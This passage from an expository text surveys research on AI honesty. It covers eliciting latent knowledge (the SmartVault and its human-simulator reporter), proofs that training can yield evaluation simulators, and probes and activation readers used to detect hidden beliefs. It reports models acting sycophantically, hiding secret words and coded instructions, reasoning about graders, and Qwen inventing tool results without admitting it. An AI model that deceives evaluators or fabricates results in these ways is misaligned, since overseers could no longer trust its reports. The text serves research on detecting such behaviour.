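| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs while making those beliefs less certain. The gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, in states the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

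The model could see the whole grid, so it had no obvious reason to be unsure where it was. After reasoning, the classifier picked the model's exact position only 13% of the time, so the apparent uncertainty may largely reflect the classifier's errors. The inferred values are also unreliable. They predicted 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and only 29% before it, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. If the values are wrong, a model that acts perfectly on its beliefs will still appear to have a gap. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because the values were estimated better.

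The same study also has evidence that is easier to interpret. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted its reasoning at many points to ask about its surroundings and its preferred move. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of its six answers about the surroundings switched between right and wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases. So a change in the preferred move rarely came with a corrected mistake about where things were.

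The text of the reasoning had a much stronger effect. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time its original preference was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that preference was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in fewer than 10% of cases.

### Inferring a model's costs

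If an observer trusts a model's stated probabilities, they can use them to work out what the model cares about. Suppose a model must diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, and switches to "ill" at a stated probability of 20%. At that point, the expected cost of a false alarm equals the expected cost of a missed illness:

$$0.8\,c_{\text{false alarm}}=0.2\,c_{\text{missed illness}}.$$

The model therefore treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to three options by adding a penalty for deferring, and assumes softmax choice. It uses the same four models and medical tasks as the earlier tests.

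The inferred ratio is accurate only if the model acts on the probability it states. If it states 20% but acts on 10%, the true ratio is nine rather than four. Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the stated probabilities and found that the inferred ratios hardly changed. Consistent exaggeration could still distort the ratios, because it wouldn't average out.

They also asked the models directly how they weighed the two mistakes. The models usually said a missed illness was worse, relative to the other mistake, than their choices implied. The next table shows how often each model made the decision that follows from its stated probability and a given weighting of the two mistakes.

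| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from choices | Costs inferred when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

Yamin and colleagues chose the inferred costs to fit the decisions, which gives those costs an advantage. A model that always deferred would also score 100% with a deferral cost of zero, and in some tasks the models did defer on almost every patient. Even so, the models' descriptions of their own priorities predicted their decisions poorly. The last column suggests that models follow a stated probability much more closely when it is in their context as they decide.

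Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its choices in the instructed direction, but not always by the right amount. For example, if a model's choices implied a cost ratio of two and the prompt asked for eight, the new ratio was usually higher than two but could fall short of eight or exceed it. In a minority of cases, the ratio moved in the wrong direction. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up near the target, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move away from it.

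Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict how much each instruction would improve the models' decisions, judged by the costs in the prompt. When they assumed a model would adopt those costs exactly, their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs implied by the model's new choices, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they were predicting those same choices.

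Giving the models the correct probability for each patient had a less predictable effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted the improvement by keeping the inferred costs fixed and replacing the stated probability with the correct one, which should work if the correct probability changes only the models' beliefs. Their predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). With a probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. Supplying a probability to change a model's beliefs may therefore also change its apparent preferences.

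## Answers as choices: eliciting latent knowledge

A yes-or-no question gives a language model a menu of two answers, and a model that chooses answers to get good marks will pick the one it expects its evaluator to mark as correct. Suppose the question is whether a diamond is still in its vault. The model estimates a 5% chance that it is, but a 90% chance that the evaluator, who sees the vault through a camera, will think so. The model therefore answers "yes", which it expects to be marked correct with 90% probability. An observer who assumed that the model chose the answer it considered more likely to be true would wrongly infer that it put the chance of the diamond being there above one half.

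As with the voter who backed candidate B, the choice reveals a belief about other people. A scoring rule that scored answers against the diamond's actual location would solve the problem, but someone would have to check that location, and the evaluator can't observe it directly. A fact like this is called a *latent variable* for the evaluator. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable model to report its beliefs honestly, including its beliefs about latent variables.

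### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault. It guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system controls it. One part of the AI system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system picks plans whose videos look good to them. A plan that lets a robber take the diamond but puts a picture of it in front of the camera would also look good to them.

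The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that video. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in plain language. They consider training it on simple plans, where people can be sure what happened, hoping it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that conclusion as its answer. The two would answer the question of whether the diamond is still on its pedestal as follows.

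| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a fake image | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, they favour neither reporter. Adding cases like the third would penalise the direct translator for answering correctly, because the person would label those cases "yes".

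More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and the system would still be searching for plans that look good, whether or not they are.

### True answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally using *causal influence diagrams*. These are networks of arrows that show which facts influence which others, what an agent sees before it decides, and what determines its reward. A variable is observable for an agent if the agent sees it directly before deciding, and latent otherwise.

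The problem concerns variables that are latent for the person asking. The agent may see them directly, or may only be better at inferring them. In one example, a drone streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, and both receive the same data, but only the drone can interpret the measurements.

An answer is true if it matches the facts. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess, meaning the value of the variable $Y$ with the highest probability

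$$P_A(Y=y\mid o),$$

where $P_A$ stands for the probabilities in the agent's own world model and $o$ for what it has observed. An honest answer thus reveals less than an honest probability would. An agent that is 51% sure that a program works and one that is 99% sure will both honestly say that it works.

Honest answers can be false. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they get an offside call wrong, he honestly repeats their mistake. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so he ignores them and disallows a valid goal. He is also honest, but he could have made the right call by trusting them.

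Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest answer is the true one if its observations determine the answer and it is capable enough. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that performs well under a wide range of interventions must have a nearly accurate causal model. When the observations determine the answer, an accurate model gives the true answer a probability of 1. A slightly inaccurate model still gives it a probability of more than one half, so the true answer is the agent's best guess. The result is subject to the same restrictions as Richens and Everitt's theorem.

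Rewarding true answers would encourage honesty even in an agent that is often wrong. If it gets 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, it maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess. But developers can't directly observe whether an answer is true, so they have to base the reward on somebody's judgement. They also want the model to answer honestly after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded. Training therefore has to shape what the model wants, whereas a scoring rule only has to work on an agent that already wants the reward.

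### When the feedback is always right

Friedl and colleagues illustrate their main theorem, which has four premises, with an agent that checks computer code. A human engineer judges whether each program in the training set is correct, and the agent gets a reward when its answer matches the engineer's. Later, the agent will check programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

1. The reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
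2. The evaluator's best guess is right throughout training.
3. It is wrong in some situations outside training.
4. As far as the developers know, training could produce any agent that performs optimally in the training situations.

It follows that training may produce an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would mark as correct. (Friedl and colleagues prefer this name to "human simulator" because the evaluator might be a machine.)

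The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the engineer thinks. Since the engineer is right about every training program, the same answers achieve both goals in training. An agent that models the world accurately but cares only about matching the engineer therefore performs optimally in training, and by the fourth premise, training could produce it. When a program has a subtle bug, this agent's best guess is that the program is faulty, but it answers that the program is correct.

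Computer scientists call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Friedl and colleagues prove the result for any two goals that coincide in this way and then apply it to honesty. The problem resembles the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Here the developers wrote the reward function, so they know what they rewarded, but they still can't tell which goal the agent adopted.

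The proof is short because the fourth premise nearly assumes the conclusion. If training could produce any agent with a perfect record, it could produce the evaluation simulator, which has one. The abstract makes the stronger claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That doesn't follow, because a training method can use only feedback about behaviour and still reliably produce one of two agents that behave alike in training. The theorem is more useful as a list of the places where a solution could intervene.

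### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for evaluators whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose 2% of the training programs contain a kind of bug that the engineer always overlooks. An honest agent that recognises the bug earns the reward on 98% of programs, while an evaluation simulator earns it on all of them. Every agent that performs optimally in training must therefore call those faulty programs correct. This result doesn't assume that training could produce any optimal agent.

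Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 2% of programs by pressing the wrong key, the agent can't tell which ones, so its best guess about the program is also its best guess about the label. Developers should therefore worry more about whether their evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern than about how often they occur.

Friedl and colleagues prove that every such agent copies the evaluator in training, but they conclude that every such agent is the evaluation simulator, which is a stronger claim. An agent could say that programs are correct when they contain a bug the evaluator overlooked in training, and still answer honestly about new kinds of bug. An evaluation simulator may well be the more natural result, but that is a claim about how training generalises. Real training also rarely reaches the exact optimum, so it might not eliminate an honest agent that earns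 98% of the reward.

Even so, this may be the more worrying result in practice, because few developers could find evaluators who never make a predictable mistake, and people who rate chatbots tend to like answers that agree with them. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that any human mistake in the training data favours the human simulator. They set that problem aside to ask whether training could fail even without such mistakes.

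### How often would it happen?

The main theorem shows that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but not how often. That depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to produce some of the agents that fit the data more often than others.

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, but it isn't clear which reporter is simpler. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator may only have to look it up, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But the predictor might represent the vault as billions of particles, and finding the diamond among them could take more computation than predicting what a person would think after glancing at a video.

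A small experiment shows how much results can depend on the setup and on luck. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model got a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, depending on how suggestible its evaluator was. A model that had no information about the evaluator's suggestibility would gain about as much on average from agreeing as from correcting the user. In the main condition, the prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, Harris and colleagues told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level absent from training.

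The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, versus 47.9% for models trained without the labels, and accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. But these averages combine two different outcomes. Of nine training runs that differed only in random seed, six produced models that responded strongly to the labels, and three produced models that stayed as sycophantic as before.

The experiment is easier than the SmartVault because, during training, the model met some evaluators who rewarded it more for correcting the user than for agreeing, so it only had to extend a pattern it had already seen. In the SmartVault, no evaluator can detect the tampering that developers ask about. The developers could ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator who knows everything the model knows. The model would be honest if it simulated such an evaluator, but it might instead simulate a careful person with a good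 view of the camera footage.

### Choosing between reporters by looking inside

Developers can also reject the fourth premise by using evidence from inside the model. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but compute them differently. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked on the problem, offered prizes for ways to tell the two apart. The center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas from 197 proposals and gives a counterexample to each idea.

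One idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state. If the diamond is safe in one case and a robber has faked the same video in another, the direct translator gives different answers, while the human simulator gives the same answer. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would also depend on the internal state, without being more accurate.

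Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. Imagine a series of thefts in which the robber puts up a screen with a fake image faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator says the diamond is gone every time, but the human simulator abruptly switches its answer in the last case. The penalty fails if the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, because adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes.

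A third approach limits how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read. The human simulator needs the predictor's forecast of what the camera will show, while the direct translator needs the calculations behind that forecast. But working out what a person will believe can take less information than working out what is true, and then the limit favours the human simulator.

The center considers a proposal inadequate if it can describe one plausible case in which the proposal fails. That is a sensible standard for a method meant to work on any future system, but one such case doesn't show that the method would usually fail. The center itself found some of its counterexamples rather strained. One proposal compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The center expected the best compression in practice to use something like direct translation in some places and human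 imitation in others.

All of this assumes that "the diamond is in the vault" corresponds to something in the predictor's model. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the predictor records what is at each point in space, so a translator could search those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. Friedl and colleagues guarantee a correspondence by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables. Without that assumption, the agent's model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. The definition of an honest answer would then not apply, and somebody would have to decide what the honest answer is before training an agent to give it.

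### Truth probes

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, used to predict some fact from them. If a probe could detect what a model believes, developers wouldn't need to trust the model's answers.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. It shows the model many statements, each paired with its negation, and looks for a probe whose outputs $p(x)$ and $p(\neg x)$ behave like probabilities of truth. They should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The method therefore minimises the average of

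$$\bigl[p(x)+p(\neg x)-1\bigr]^2+\min\bigl(p(x),p(\neg x)\bigr)^2.$$

No human labels enter this formula, so the probe can't learn to copy a human's mistakes from them. But things other than truth also satisfy it. An inner state that tracks whether the engineer would approve a program could be perfectly coherent, like the one that tracks what most Westerners believe, and a probe that read it would get a perfect score. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this kind of objection in 2023. They also found that both this probe and one trained on labels failed to generalise in basic ways, such as to sentences containing "not".

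Labels don't remove the ambiguity. If the engineer is right about every program used to train the probe, "this program is correct" and "the engineer thinks this program is correct" fit the labels equally well, so the probe has the same problem as any other reporter. Its advantage is that a weighted sum is too simple to simulate an engineer. It can pick up the engineer's opinion only if the model has already computed it, though a model that has learned to please engineers probably has.

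Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model wrote Bob's wrong one, often on harder questions than those used to train the probes. This was encouraging because the probes were detecting more than what the model was about to write. However, the researchers had taught the models both the right answers and the errors, and a simple cue determined which the models gave.

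### Asking another model to read the activations

More recent methods use a language model in place of the probe. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives as part of its input. The training set has about a million examples, with questions about instructions the other model received, properties of a text such as whether a statement is true, and the words just before or after the activations.

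Karvonen and colleagues tested these oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes these models. In one test, 20 versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions that it would not reveal.

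| Secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier method that looks inside |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
| Coded instruction | 59% | 52% |

The oracles had never seen activations from the secret-keeping models, so what they learned carried over to new models. They still failed to name the word about four times in five. Simple text-only methods remained competitive. The best one had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is" as if the user were writing it, and it beat the oracle on one of three tests.

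*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training an oracle on the activations of secret-keeping models can give it blind spots for particular concepts, so such training doesn't necessarily make it better at finding secrets.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a list of questions. One model describes an activation in ordinary English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description earns a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Both models first learn from summaries of the preceding text. After this warm-up stage, no evaluator judges whether a description is right.

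Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions contain things a model can't or won't say when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essay writer's native language. They then replaced each text with descriptions of Qwen's own activations at four to eight points in the text. Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

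This suggests Qwen had picked up information it didn't use in its answers. The result may not apply to more capable models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, which leaves less room for the descriptions to improve its accuracy.

### Whose knowledge is it?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings that models used to describe activations often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model under study, and that a reader could pass existing tests using only the transcript of the conversation. A description stating that the diamond is gone may therefore reflect only the describing model's belief.

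*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a control for guessing from the user's message. It uses twelve models that each hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Models built from the same base receive the same user message whichever word they hide. The descriptions named the right word at 14–27% of positions in the text, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. A describer guessing from the user's message would have named the wrong words about as often as the right one.

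Rebuilding an activation accurately doesn't guarantee that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the description only has to contain enough information to produce a good copy. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a second reward from an AI judge, which rewards claims it can verify and penalises those it can refute. A short period of this training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The extra reward also brings back an evaluator, which can't help with claims it can't check.

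### What the model believes, or what it expects others to say

The methods so far show that a model's activations contain information it doesn't state. For the code-checking agent, developers need to know whether that information is about the program or the engineer. Current models may well represent both. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers studying Claude Opus 4.8 during training found cases where it appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

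Two of their tests on Qwen come close to this question. In one, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. An AI judge then had to say, from a description of Qwen's activations, whether the mark had misled Qwen. Scores improved early in training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised them further. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the mark.

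The other test gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. Qwen sometimes invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of its activations then mentioned "mock license records" or "fake wallet audit results", which Qwen was unlikely to expect the user to believe. This test is better evidence than the first that the method can find something other than an expected opinion. But Bazzani and Mossing found that the results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method. The broken tool was also part of the conversation, so the activations may have reflected that fact without Qwen judging its answer to be false.

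*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar objection to descriptions in which a model believes it is being tested. The internal state might represent only that the prompt looks artificial, or that it is formatted like a benchmark. Researchers who changed the prompt or edited the state would see the same results in all three cases.

Developers of the code-checking agent could create cases where the two readings disagree by planting bugs that they know the engineer will miss. If a probe classifies the code as faulty when the engineer would call it correct, it isn't detecting the model's prediction of the engineer's opinion. It could still be detecting a prediction of what the developers will say, since they know about the bugs. No labelled example can rule this out, because the model could be predicting the answer of whoever supplied the label.

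A choice with consequences would be more informative. The developers could have the agent pick one of two programs to run, and reward it if the program doesn't crash. If they edit the internal state that the probe reads as "faulty" and the agent switches to the other program, the state is guiding its choice in a task where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This is Savage's method again, since the prize is the same for either program. The developers would still have to assume that the agent wants the reward, and that the state means the same thing for bugs that no test run would reveal.
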